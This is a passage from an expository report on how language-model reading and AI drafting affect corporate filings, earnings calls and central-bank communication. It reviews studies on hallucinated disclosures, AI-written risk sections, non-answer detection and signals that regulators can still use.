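| Read the full text, then its own structured restatement of the disclosure's facts | 8.5 |
| Took notes on each part and used only the notes | −0.1 |

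The restatement worked for all twelve companies, and it worked equally well when the researchers wrote it themselves. Turning on the commercial model's extended reasoning did not restore the effect in the longest text and weakened it in the shortest.

The model produced the restatement in answer to a question about the particular risk, so an investor would have to know what to ask. In the short text, the restatement raised the effect from 3.2 points to 12.6, which may be an overreaction, since nobody knows how much a given disclosure should move a judgment. Liu and Liu call their paper a "very preliminary draft", and the sample is only twelve companies.

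### Whether length can hide bad news

Long filings can hide bad news from people who don't read to the end. The results from Liu and Liu suggest that length may hide it from machines as well. This is an inference, because Liu and Liu added the extra text themselves and did not study whether companies lengthen their filings to hide bad news.

If the inference is right, adding text may hide a disclosure better than moving it to the back. In an 8,000-token text, the disclosure had the same effect whether it came 1,000 or 5,500 tokens before the final question. Lengthening the text to 32,000 tokens while keeping the distance at 1,000 reduced the effect. The kind of text may matter too. Surrounding the disclosure with other companies' risk disclosures reduced the commercial model's response in the short text from 5.5 points to 3.7, and at 8,000 tokens the disclosure made default seem less likely.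 A risk section full of generic warnings might obscure a serious one, although the smaller main model did not show this pattern.

In the note-taking test, summarising made the problem with long documents worse. The notes left out the disclosure in all 24 trials at 2,000 tokens and in 21 of 24 at 128,000. The notes had a length limit, and the model filled them with revenue, expenses and cash before it reached any paragraph about risk. A more specific question or a higher limit might have kept the disclosure in the notes.

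Researchers have widely cited *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) for the opposite conclusion, that AI summaries make filings more useful, but Kim and colleagues withdrew the paper after a co-author failed to replicate its results. It had reported that ChatGPT's summaries were much shorter than the original filings and explained share-price reactions better. It had also proposed a measure of padding and linked padded filings to less efficient share prices. These findings no longer count as evidence, and later work that cites the paper for the value of summaries needs other support.

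The withdrawal does not show that summaries are useless, and newer research examines more precisely how they fail. LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* describes a July 2026 paper by William Grieser and co-authors that distinguishes omission, where a model leaves out something in the original, from injection, where it adds something that was not there. The notes in Liu and Liu's experiment failed by omission, which an investor who reads only the summary cannot notice.

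## What companies leave out, and what AI drafting removes

A summary can omit a fact that is in a filing, but a company can also leave the fact out of its text. It must include certain information in its 10-K, but it can choose whether to publish a forecast of its sales or earnings. AI drafting can also remove information by replacing details about a company with phrases that would suit any company. A study that counts negative words could miss both kinds of omission.

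### Why silence usually looks bad

Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each manager knows the company's value and can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie. If every company stayed silent, investors would price them all at 50, the average, so every company worth more than 50 would gain by publishing. The silent companies would then be worth 25 on average, so those worth more than 25 would publish too. The average for the rest would fall to 12.5, and the process would continue until only the worst company had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in 1981.

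Real companies often stay silent. One explanation, from Ronald Dye in 1985, is that investors can't always tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Careless reading also makes silence hard to interpret. If investors overlook one disclosure in ten, a weak company can stay silent and hope investors think they missed its disclosure. In the example, 24 percent of companies would then stay silent.

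Software that never overlooks a disclosure should therefore make it riskier for companies to stay silent. The view that machine readers discipline companies rests on this reasoning, which depends on the software detecting when a company has left something out.

### How AI errors can protect a silent company

Language models sometimes invent an answer when they have none, an error called hallucination. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper that the accounting professor Jeremy Bertomeu has presented, adds this error to the theory of silence. In its model, either a human or an AI reads for the investor, and the manager doesn't know in advance which. The AI catches every disclosure, but if the company has published nothing, the AI reports an invented figure that looks just like a real one. The invented figures have the same spread as companies' true values,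 so they are not flattering on average.

If AI does half the reading and humans never overlook a disclosure, companies worth less than about 30 stay silent. The table shows the expected price for a company worth 30, right at that cutoff.

| Who reads | Company publishes | Company stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 | 15 |
| AI | 27 | 42 on average |
| Either, with equal chances | 28.5 | 28.5 |

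A human who finds no disclosed figure for a company knows that it is worth between 0 and 30, and prices it at 15. For the same company, the AI invents a figure. About 30 percent of the time the figure is below 30, and investors recognise it as invented because no company would publish a figure that low, so they price the company at 15. The rest of the time the figure could be a real disclosure from a better company, and the price averages about 54.

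The other effect is a discount on honest disclosures. Thirty of every 100 companies are silent, and the AI invents a figure for each of them. For every 100 real reports of any figure above 30, investors therefore also see 30 invented ones. When the AI reports a value $v$ above the border, they pay

$$P(v) = \frac{v + Fm}{1 + F},$$

where $F$ is the share of companies that are silent and $m$ is the average value of those companies. With $v = 30$, $F = 0.3$ and $m = 15$, the price is about 27. Publishing has become less rewarding and silence less costly, so more companies choose silence.

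This formula follows the standard rule for combining probabilities. The paper's equation includes the chance of disclosure twice, which gives real disclosures too little weight, but correcting it only moves the border in this example from 29 to 30.

A larger share of companies stays silent as AI does more of the reading. The share is close to zero when the readers are humans who miss nothing, 18 percent when AI does a quarter of the reading, and 50 percent when AI does all of it.

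Those results assume that the AI invents a figure whenever a company stays silent. If AI does all the reading but invents a figure for only one silent company in ten, and recognises the silence of the rest, 9 percent of companies stay silent. That is far fewer than the 24 percent that stay silent when human readers overlook one disclosure in ten. The researchers reach the same conclusion in an extension of their model, where AI reduces disclosure only if its inventions are a serious enough problem compared with human oversights.

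In another extension, when the AI doesn't invent a figure, it can find the true figure elsewhere, such as in public records that are hard to search. Companies then publish less, no matter how rarely the AI makes mistakes. But investors may still end up better informed, because they no longer depend on companies for the figure.

### Fewer forecasts after ChatGPT

The researchers tested whether a real language model makes such errors. They picked 50 companies that had forecast their earnings per share for fiscal 2020 and 50 that had not, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for each company's forecast 100 times. The model made up a forecast in 61.5 percent of its answers about companies that had not published one. In 23.3 percent of its answers about companies that had, it wrongly reported that there was no forecast.

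The first figure supports the model, but the second contradicts its assumption that AI never misses a disclosure. GPT-3.5 also had to answer questions about forecasts without any documents, so the test measured what it remembered. An investor who gives a current AI model the earnings release should see far fewer errors of either kind.

The researchers mainly tested whether companies published fewer forecasts after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They couldn't observe which companies' investors used AI, so they looked at the analysts following each company. They classed 1,944 of 6,689 analysts as technical because their online résumés listed skills such as machine learning or a degree in a subject such as engineering or mathematics. Of the 1,252 American companies in the study, 525 had at least one technical analyst at the end of 2021.

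They then compared the two groups of companies from 2021 to 2023 using difference-in-differences.

| Subject of forecast | Average share of companies issuing one in a quarter | Extra change for companies with technical analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Any financial measure | 33.8% | 6.7 percentage points lower |
| Earnings per share | 15.4% | 5.7 points lower |
| Sales | 25.8% | 5.1 points lower |

The first row amounts to a fall of about a fifth. The groups had moved together before ChatGPT's release, but a gap opened in the following quarter and widened during 2023. The gap was concentrated in companies with operations abroad. The researchers had predicted this because an AI is more likely to mistake unrelated information for a company's statement when the company is complicated. The pattern was much weaker when they measured complexity by the number of regions a company reports on.

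Companies with technical analysts seem to have cut their forecasts more, but it is much less certain that AI errors were the reason. A survey that the researchers cite found that 46 percent of American workers with technical degrees used generative AI at work, against 40 percent of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. Most other analysts probably have the second kind of degree. Six points seems a small difference to explain a fall of a fifth in forecasts. Companies that attract technical analysts may also be in industries whose prospects became harder to predict in 2023, which would give their managers an ordinary reason to stop forecasting.

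The test of whether analysts discount companies' disclosures more since ChatGPT is also weak. Analysts usually revise their forecasts toward a new forecast from management. At companies with technical analysts, the estimates imply that analysts moved by about 37 cents for every dollar of difference between the two forecasts before ChatGPT, and by less than 2 cents afterwards. A drop that large is hard to believe. For good news alone, the estimates imply that analysts moved in the opposite direction to management. The test uses only 619 observations, 260 of them for good news, so at least the size of the estimated effect is unreliable.

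Other results fit the model better. After ChatGPT's release, among companies that published no forecast, those with technical analysts had relatively higher earnings in the following quarter and higher share valuations. The model predicts this because better companies join the group that publishes no forecast, and investors become less suspicious of that group. Among companies that did publish forecasts, the proportion of earnings news that share prices reflected within three days rose by about 18 percentage points more at those with technical analysts than at those without, in the year after the release.

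The researchers found no clear overall change in how much information share prices contained. They suggest that faster reading may have made up for less to read, but they warn that the period was short and that their tests do not rule out other explanations. One is that investors with AI already know more, so managers have less reason to issue forecasts. The researchers doubt this because prices did not become more informative overall.

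If the main result holds up, companies also respond to machine readers by leaving information out, which research on tone has missed. When a company stops issuing forecasts, there is no forecast sentence to score, and the remaining text may sound the same as before.

### How much official text AI writes

Some companies now have AI write the first draft of their quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit. The Wall Street Journal found ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise doing this, according to *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025). ON Semiconductor's finance chief said his company was reaching the point of telling AI, "Write the whole section for me".

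American companies have no specific duty to say whether AI helped write a financial report, according to an article on the Controllers Council website. A company may not even know how much AI was used. Chiu (2025) notes in *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting* that many employees use AI for their work without any official policy. Researchers therefore have to estimate AI use from the text.

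Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, did this for 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from United Nations country teams. They had a language model reduce texts from before ChatGPT to bullet points, then expand the points into new texts. This gave them human and AI versions of similar material. They counted how often each word appeared in the two versions, then estimated what mixture of them would best match the words in later press releases.

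A single word shows the principle, with invented numbers. Suppose "underscore" appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 5 percent of AI sentences and 2 percent of new sentences. If $\alpha$ is the share of new sentences that AI wrote, then

$$2 = (1-\alpha)\times 1 + \alpha \times 5,$$

so $\alpha$ is 25 percent. With many words and thousands of texts, the method can give a fairly precise share for the whole collection, even though it can't say who wrote any one sentence.

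To measure the error, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI texts in known proportions, from 0 to 25 percent AI. Their estimates for press releases were always too high, by at most 3.3 percentage points. For example, they estimated 2 to 3 percent AI text in collections that contained none. The last column below shows the estimates minus the error measured at similar levels.

| Press releases | Latest estimate of AI text | Period | After subtracting the usual error |
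|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 23.8% | September 2024 | about 21% |
| PRNewswire | 16.5% | September 2024 | about 13% |
| United Nations country teams | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 | about 11% |

AI text spread quickly from early 2023 on Newswire and PRNewswire, which distribute companies' announcements, then levelled off around the end of that year. At the United Nations, the estimated share of AI text rose from 3.1 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1 percent in the third, then grew more slowly. Country teams in Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest share, at about 20 percent.

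The levelling off may mean that most people willing to use AI were already using it, or that newer models had become harder to detect. Liang and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily. The figures also stop in September 2024, so they probably understate how much text AI writes now.

Companies use AI much less in the texts that investors study most closely. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites research that found AI had written up to 4.5 percent of new text in several kinds of financial disclosure in 2024. It also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60 percent of investor-relations staff said they used AI at work. Both figures can be right, because staff can use AI to summarise analysts' reports or prepare for questions without pasting its sentences into a filing.

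Press releases also cover topics from new products to charity events, and many come from small companies that never file a 10-K. Liang and colleagues studied job advertisements and found that small, young companies used AI text the most. Large listed companies have more staff to write and lawyers who worry about errors in filings.

### AI text in earnings calls

AI can draft the prepared remarks for an earnings call, but it can't easily write an executive's live answers. Irons (2025), in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, used this difference to check what two commercial detectors were picking up, running them on calls from before and after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023. AI-like text became more common in the prepared remarks but not in the answers.

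This makes it more likely that companies were drafting with AI. If executives had only picked up new business phrases, their answers should have changed too. The comparison can't rule out that companies were polishing their scripts more thoroughly by hand, since a detector might misclassify very smooth human prose as AI text.

Irons found that AI-like text was more positive and forward-looking than other text, and expressed less uncertainty. Its tone was also less closely related to share returns. This could happen if AI made every company sound similarly upbeat. Investors would then learn less from a company's optimism and pay more attention to sentences that seemed to be the executives' own.

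*More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024, also found that AI text was more positive, but drew a more favourable conclusion about its effects. Companies with more AI text had larger share-price responses to their earnings releases, narrower bid-ask spreads, and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. The benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone. This supports the idea that AI made the calls easier to understand, since an editor can help an unclear speaker more than a clear one.

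Well-run companies might have adopted AI sooner, which could also explain the benefits. The study addresses this with instrumental variables, a method that uses a factor that affects a company's use of AI but has no other influence on how investors respond. It concludes that AI text probably caused the benefits, though this depends on the chosen factor meeting that condition.

The same study found that managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less AI text, which counts against the fear that AI mainly helps companies deceive. They may prefer to choose every word themselves, or may worry more about lawsuits. But they may also edit AI drafts more heavily, which makes the AI text harder to detect, so the finding is better evidence of how much recognisable AI text they publish than of how often they use AI.

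### AI text in risk sections

Risk sections had a reputation for vague, repetitive writing long before ChatGPT. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Dyer and co-authors, which found that American 10-Ks as a whole had grown longer and more redundant. One might have expected AI to cut the padding.

AI drafting seems to have removed some useful detail too. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study by Giulia Redigolo, an accounting professor, and Niccolò Marcarini of more than 5 million sentences from American companies' risk sections between 2019 and 2024. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but they were also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company.

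To take an invented example, a company might write, "Our only supplier of battery casings is in Taiwan, and we hold three weeks of stock." An AI draft could turn this into "Disruptions in our supply chain could adversely affect our operations." The second sentence is shorter and readable, but an investor can no longer learn from it that a month-long closure of one factory would stop production. A tone score might barely distinguish the two sentences, since both describe a risk.

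Investors reacted less to filings with more AI text. In the minutes after release, trading volumes were lower, and prices moved less and took longer to move. Esade suggests that standard language may make new information harder to spot, especially on days when many companies file at once. Its other explanation is that investors may have learned to expect little from sections written in such language and stopped reading them closely.

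A company with nothing new to report might also be more willing to let AI write its risk section. Investors would then react less because the section contained less news, whether or not AI wrote it. Comparing companies whose risks had clearly changed, such as those that had just lost a main supplier, would help separate the effect of having less news from the effect of using AI.

The number of sentences that the detector classed as AI-written rose by 38 percent after ChatGPT's release, but people may have written many of them. Hardly any company was drafting its risk section with a language model in 2019, so most of the sentences the detector flagged before the release must have been false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flagged 5 sentences in every 100 both before and after the release. A 38 percent rise would bring the total flagged to 6.9 in every 100, and people would still have written 5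 of those, or 72 percent.

Much of what the study calls AI text may therefore be human text that reads like it. If detectors tend to flag bland, standard prose, filings with many flagged sentences would tend to be bland and standard whoever wrote them. The rise in flagged text after November 2022 is better evidence of AI use than the differences between companies, because companies wrote standard prose before that date too. The finding that investors respond less to generic risk sections could still be right, even if people wrote most of them.

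### Why the studies disagree

The studies give opposite impressions partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Text | What the researchers measured | Result where there was more AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *More Than Human* | Earnings calls, 2015–2024 | Response to the earnings release, trading costs and analysts' errors | Investors seemed better informed |
| Irons | Earnings calls around the release of GPT-4 | How closely tone was related to share returns | Tone was less informative |
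| Esade | Risk sections, 2019–2024 | Trading and price movements just after filing | Investors reacted less |

The two studies of calls can both be right. A company announces new figures on almost every call, and an AI draft may explain them more clearly while making the tone more uniform. Investors would then respond more to the earnings and less to the optimism. That would suit anyone who wants to know how the company is doing, but it would make tone scores less useful to the funds that rely on them.

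A risk section has no new earnings figures to explain, and its value lies mostly in details that apply to one company, so losing those details matters more than it does in an earnings call script. Analysts on a call can also ask about something the script left out, but nobody gets to ask about a risk section on the day it appears.

The stronger disagreement, about the size of market reactions, will be hard to settle while each study uses its own detector. Running the same detector on the calls and risk sections of the same companies would show whether the kind of text explains the difference. Better still, a few companies could keep the AI's first draft and every later edit, so that researchers wouldn't need a detector.

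Esade also reports that filings with more AI text attracted more trading by retail investors, although share prices overall did not clearly become less accurate. Professionals can make up for a vague risk section with other sources, but retail investors are more likely to rely on the section itself and may find it more convincing if it reads smoothly.

Both studies of calls found AI text more positive, so AI drafting could account for some of the rise in positive tone since 2022. At the levels of AI use measured in 2024, the effect on word counts was probably small. If AI wrote 4.5 percent of a company's text and used half as many negative words as people do, negative words would fall from 1.63 to about 1.59 per 100 words. That is less than half the fall that Cao and colleagues linked to a one standard deviation increase in machine downloads after 2011. The effect could be several times larger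 at a company where AI drafts whole sections.

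## Which signals overseers can still use

A company can improve its tone in an afternoon, and AI drafting can improve it unintentionally. Overseers (outsiders with a duty to check an institution, such as securities regulators, bank supervisors and legislators) therefore need signals that are harder to fake. If a signal is hard for every company to fake, companies also have less room to differ in how much they inflate their scores, and those differences make inflated scores hard to correct.

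The table ranks five company signals from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is partly a judgement, because the studies below test how well the signals predict trouble, not how hard they are to fake.

| Signal | How a company could fake it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | Replace or drop negative words | A few hours of editing |
| The same tone in a press release and a call | Have one person edit both | A few more hours, and some coordination |
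| Direct answers to analysts | Rehearse replies that sound specific | Executives' time, and the risk of a follow-up question |
| Little change from last year's filing | Leave out new risks | Lawsuits and penalties if an omitted risk causes losses |
| Conduct that matches claims | Hire people, buy equipment, file patents | Real spending |

### Different tones in the release and the call

Companies publish a press release with their quarterly results and hold an earnings call about half an hour apart. *Mixed Messages* (Tabatabaei, 2025) compares the tone of the two for S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2023, using the finance word list. The score is $(P-N)/(P+N)$, where $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of positive and negative words, so a text with 64 positive words and 36 negative ones scores 0.28. Amazon's release for the second quarter of 2013 scored 0.28, while executives' remarks on the call scored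 −0.55. The release promoted a video licensing deal and the Kindle's spread to new countries. On the call, executives mentioned neither and said they expected an operating loss in the next quarter.

Tabatabaei called an announcement inconsistent if one score was above zero and the other below. Companies that made such announcements tended to have lower sales and profits in the following quarter. Their insiders also sold more shares. From the second to the fifth day after the announcement, insiders' net sales were about $750,000 a day higher than the comparison group's. The average for all days was $284,000. A regulator could use the pattern to decide which insider sales to examine.

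The evidence that mixed messages delay bad news in share prices is weaker. Tabatabaei used announcements where both the release and the call were negative as the baseline. When the release was positive and the call negative, returns were 0.94 percentage points higher around the announcement and 0.94 points lower from day 21 to day 40. But returns in that later period were also 0.64 points lower when both texts were positive, so only 0.3 points of the delayed fall are specific to the mismatch, well within the margin of error.

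Many mismatches in tone between a release and the call that follows are probably harmless. A release often carries a long legal warning, full of negative words, that executives shorten on the call. A positive release followed by a negative call deserves more attention than the reverse. That signal may not last, because a company that learns of it can run both drafts through the same word list first.

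### Refusals to answer

Executives can prepare for analysts' questions but can't choose them. Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010) found in *Does Silence Speak?* that executives leave many of these questions unanswered. In *Non-Answers During Conference Calls*, Zakolyukina, Gow and Larcker found that the share was about 11 percent, stable over time and similar across industries. Their program looked for three kinds of explicit non-answer, which Stanford GSB's *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* lists as refusing, being unable to answer, and offering to talk after the call.

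Companies can have innocent reasons for not answering a question. Zakolyukina and colleagues found more non-answers where competition was stronger, particularly to questions about products, since competitors listen to the calls. Companies about to issue shares or debt were more open in general but answered fewer questions about future performance, probably because their lawyers worry about forecasts that turn out wrong. A regulator should therefore compare a company with its own past calls and with competitors facing similar questions.

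Investors seem to dislike non-answers, whatever the reason for them. IWH's *Analysis of earnings calls* (2023), a press release from a German economic research institute, describes a study of 1.2 million answers from 2002 to 2019. The researchers trained a program to recognise non-answers by three-word phrases such as "I don't know" and "back to you". Share prices fell after calls with more non-answers. Executives can learn to avoid these phrases as easily as they can avoid the words on a list of negative terms.

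Language models can detect non-answers that contain no stock phrase, but they often disagree about which answers qualify. *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts* (Liang and Carrasco Kind, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on 107,564 exchanges from 2019 to 2024. GPT-4 found non-answers in 15,645 exchanges and Llama in 12,689, but they agreed on only 9,422. When asked again about the same exchanges, GPT-4 gave the same answer 76 percent of the time and Llama 69 percent, so a regulator who relied on a single reading by one model would sometimes be acting on chance.

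Even so, calls with more non-answers tended to have larger errors in analysts' earnings forecasts. By a rough conversion of the estimates, one and a half more non-answers on a call went with errors about 12 percent larger than average. When the researchers separated the types of non-answer, only direct refusals showed the link. Refusals may not have caused the errors, since uncertainty about a company's future makes its earnings harder to forecast and questions about it harder to answer.

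Partly evasive answers are harder to detect than fully evasive ones. In *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) tested models on 1,000 exchanges that people had labelled direct, partly evasive or fully evasive. They scored each model by F1, a measure that is high only if the model catches most cases and raises few false alarms. Their own small model scored 92.4 percent on fully evasive answers and 80.1 percent on partly evasive ones, and the larger commercial models showed a similar gap. People also found partly evasive answers difficult to label. When a second person labelled 100 of the exchanges, 10 of the 11 disagreements involved that class.

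The model's errors suggest how an executive could adapt. Asked how much a price cut will reduce profit, an executive might list three cost-saving projects without giving a number. Human labellers tended to mark such replies as partly evasive, but the model often classified them as direct because they were specific. It also made the opposite mistake with honest answers. It classified "We do expect it to occur soon" as evasive because the timing was vague, even though the reply answered a yes-or-no question.

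False alarms would also be more common in real calls than in the test, where a third of the answers were fully evasive. Suppose a model catches 92 percent of evasive answers and wrongly flags 4 percent of the others. In the test, 92 percent of its flags would be right. If only 11 percent of answers are evasive, the share drops to

$$\frac{0.92 \times 0.11}{0.92 \times 0.11 + 0.04 \times 0.89} \approx 0.74,$$

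so about a quarter of the flags would be wrong. Someone would have to read the flagged answers before contacting a company.

### Answers that sound scripted

Some executives answer every question, but from a script. The American Accounting Association's *Scripted answers in earnings conference calls?* describes a study by Joshua Lee of 40,820 calls by 2,861 companies. People write differently from how they talk, so Lee measured how closely the style of executives' answers matched that of their prepared remarks. A close match suggested that someone had written the answers in advance.

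The fifth of companies with the most scripted answers lost 0.2 percent relative to the market over two days, while the average company gained 0.1 percent. Their unexpected earnings over the next two quarters were 12.5 percent below the average for all companies. Analysts also lowered their forecasts more after scripted calls. The most scripted tenth of companies were about 20 percent less likely than the least scripted tenth to give a forecast during the call.

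Lee warned that an executive who isn't fluent may simply prefer to have answers ready. He suggested listening for a switch within one call from spontaneous answers to scripted-sounding ones, which may point to a sensitive subject. Supervisors can use this to decide what to ask about next.

Overseers can also detect stock answers by comparing executives' answers with a chatbot's. Bai, Boyson and colleagues (2024), in *Executives vs. Chatbots*, gave ChatGPT a summary of the prepared remarks and the earlier questions and answers, then asked it to answer the next question as an executive would. They used the difference between its answer and the real one to measure new information. In one example, the executive gave monthly figures on shipment weights, whereas the chatbot said only that the team was very focused on the issue.

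One weakness of the measure is that an answer that changes the subject will also differ from the chatbot's, so an overseer would need to check whether the answer was relevant as well as unexpected. The study covers calls from 2004 to 2020, before executives could compare a planned answer with ChatGPT's. Executives can now make that comparison and add a few harmless details so that their answer differs from the chatbot's.

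An executive's voice may be harder to control than wording, and in Chen and Zhang's study the system that used sound did much better than one that used text alone. But late filings followed 212 of the study's 1,039 calls, or about one in five. Late filings are presumably much rarer among ordinary companies, so a regulator using the system would see more false alarms than the researchers did.

Better rehearsal would weaken most of these signals, and many companies still rehearse little. IR Impact reports that roughly 22 percent of public companies don't formally rehearse for questions and that nearly half spend two hours or less on it. It also warns that AI summaries emphasise the beginning of an answer. An executive could therefore open with a confident sentence and leave the evasive part for later, where a supervisor who reads only summaries might miss it.

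### Changes from last year's filing

Companies tend to reuse last year's annual report, so a change suggests someone had a reason to make it. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020) compared American 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's earlier filings. An investor who bought the companies whose filings had changed least and bet against those whose filings had changed most would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percent a month more than standard risk factors explain, or up to 7 percent a year.

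Trading returns depended on which part of the filing changed. Sorting companies only by changes to their risk sections returned 1.88 percent a month, or more than 22 percent a year, though with a wider margin of error. Sorting by changes in what companies said about lawsuits returned 0.71 percent a month. Changes to the 10-K also predicted lower earnings and bankruptcies, which matter more to a supervisor than trading profits do.

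Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with Baxter, a maker of medical products. In its 10-K of February 23, 2010, Baxter mentioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 71 percent more often than in its previous 10-K, and its Colleague infusion pump 182 percent more often. It also changed a warning of possible "additional charges" for the pump to one of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price hardly moved. In late April the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell more than 20 percent in the two weeks around the articles.

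A simple measure of similarity is the number of distinct words that two versions share, divided by the number that appear in either. Baxter's sentence had 15 distinct words and gained five, so the similarity between the two versions is 15/20, or 0.75. Adding five harmless words would give the same figure. A supervisor can use the measure to decide where to read, but a person or a language model still has to judge what the change means.

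Changes to filings were informative partly because omitting bad news is risky. About 86 percent of the changes were negative, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that lawsuits are one reason, since shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company omitted. A company can easily make its filing look unchanged by copying the old text, but if it knows of a serious new risk, the copied text may become evidence against it.

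A company can make an important new sentence harder to find by rewording its whole risk section every year, and AI can do the rewording in minutes. New sentences would also become harder to find if many companies started using AI to redraft old text, even if none of them meant to hide anything. Supervisors could compare the facts in two versions, such as named suppliers, amounts and dates, and ignore changes in phrasing.

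The study's results stop at 2014, so they can't show whether changes in filings still predict anything. Traders who read the study may have since eliminated the profits from trading on these changes, but the changes could still warn a supervisor of trouble, as tone could.

### Claims about AI and what companies do

Companies have an incentive to exaggerate their use of AI, and outsiders can partly check their claims. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examines 26,279 passages about AI in filings by S&P 500 companies. A passage counted as describing actual use only if it identified the company or one of its units, an AI technology, and an application, and described the use as current. "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would qualify, but a plan to build such a system would not.

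From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent, but passages about actual use became only 3.3 times as frequent, so the share describing actual use fell from 25.76 to 13.45 percent. Most of the added text was general or unclear, and relatively little described plans or trials. Karasan used checks of 1,000 passages to correct for the language model's errors, but some of those checks also used AI, and the estimates do not account for mistakes in the checks.

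A lower share does not show that companies were lying, because some of the general passages may warn investors about real risks from AI. Overseers can best use the four criteria as a list of what to ask for. A company can write a sentence that meets all four at no extra cost, but an investigator can then test its claim.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes a program that makes that comparison for 4,892 listed Chinese companies. AI-washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's AI abilities. The program extracts individual claims from reports and checks them against the company's images, videos, patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment. It achieved an F1 score of 88.2 percent, 17.4 points higher than the best text-only program.

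Part of that lead may come from how the researchers labelled the data. They first picked out companies that mentioned AI unusually often and invested unusually little in it, and experts then reviewed a sample. A program given investment data has an advantage because the companies were chosen partly by their investment. The researchers also compared the labels with 1,247 cases that China's securities regulator had confirmed, which are a better standard but include only companies the regulator caught.

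Faking conduct costs money, but some conduct is cheaper to fake. A company can advertise AI jobs and never fill them, or file trivial patents, but buying thousands of chips for show would make little sense. An honest company can also look suspicious if it rents an AI service from a supplier, because it may have no patents, specialists or hardware of its own. A supervisor could ask it for the supplier's contract and bills.

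### Statements, speeches and votes at central banks

Central banks also reveal more when they can't control every word. In *The Fed's Fine-Tune*, Byun, Fees and colleagues (2026) used a BERT-type model to label each paragraph of the Federal Reserve's communications hawkish, dovish or neutral. They then calculated the usual score, which leaves out neutral text, and compared it with the Fed's interest rate at the same meeting and later ones.

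| | FOMC statement | Press conference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the rate at the same meeting | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Highest correlation with a later rate | 0.79, seven meetings ahead | 0.87, nine meetings ahead |
| Scores of exactly −1, 0 or 1 | More than three-quarters | About a quarter |

The last row suggests why the press conference is more informative about the future. A statement with four hawkish paragraphs and no dovish ones scores 1, the maximum. A press conference with 30 hawkish paragraphs and 10 dovish ones scores 0.5, which shows that the chair has doubts. In the summer of 2023, Fed statements were entirely hawkish, but the press conferences contained some dovish remarks, and traders often lowered their interest rate expectations while listening.

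The difference between 0.87 and 0.79 is less impressive than it looks, because the two effects were not significantly different when Byun and colleagues estimated them separately. When the researchers put both scores in one equation, the statement was related to rates over roughly the next year, and the press conference to rates from about six months ahead, with the strongest link at 12 meetings, or a year and a half. This is better evidence that the two texts contain different information. But the Fed has held press conferences only since 2011, a period with few complete cycles of rising and falling rates, so the 85 press conferences amount to far fewer than 85 independent observations.

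The data also end in April 2025, before Kevin Warsh became chair. His statements are shorter and leave less text to score, which should make his answers to reporters more important, but he may not hint at future rates the way Jerome Powell did. A chair could rehearse vaguer answers, but deliberately misleading ones would hurt the Fed, because later rate decisions would expose them and the Fed needs people to believe what it says.

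Chairs' speeches predicted rates less well than either text, and they can also differ from what policymakers say in private. *The Effects of Information Gaps in Central Bank Communications* (Hassall, 2025) compares the Fed's public communications from 1993 to 2019, including statements and speeches, with the minutes of its meetings. Hassall trained a program to predict from a speech's wording how traders' interest rate expectations would change, then ran it on the minutes. He measured the gap between the two by subtracting the minutes' score from the speech's.

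These gaps accounted for 11 percent of the variation in traders' surprises. The figure may be somewhat too high, because Hassall's program learned to score speeches from the same market reactions that the gaps were meant to explain. Traders couldn't have avoided the surprises by reading the minutes, which come out weeks after the meeting.

Hassall does not claim that the Fed misled anyone. In his model, a central bank leaves gaps because precise communication takes time and effort, and the gaps average zero. Listeners respond by giving its words a weight of

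$$k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_z^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real news and $\sigma_z^2$ the variance of the gaps. If the gaps vary a quarter as much as the news, the weight is 0.8. A legislature could use the averages as a check. If one official's speeches were more reassuring than the minutes year after year, imprecision would be a poor explanation. The Fed could close the gap by editing the minutes to match the speeches, however, and the five-year delay on transcripts would protect it for a while.

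Votes and rate decisions are the hardest signals to fake. The Fed can't sound tough on inflation indefinitely while cutting rates, because anyone can see the rate. In tests by Byun and colleagues, the last rate alone predicted the outcome of the next meeting about as well as the statement's tone did. A dissenting vote also puts a member's disagreement on record. But members can vote for a decision they dislike, so a unanimous vote may hide disagreement. Warsh plans to hold one meeting in 2027 without a rate vote, and that meeting will not provide this signal.

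### A case with mixed signals

Suppose a listed company that lends money to car buyers publishes a more cheerful annual report than last year's. All the figures are invented.

| Signal | Last year | This year | What it tells a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
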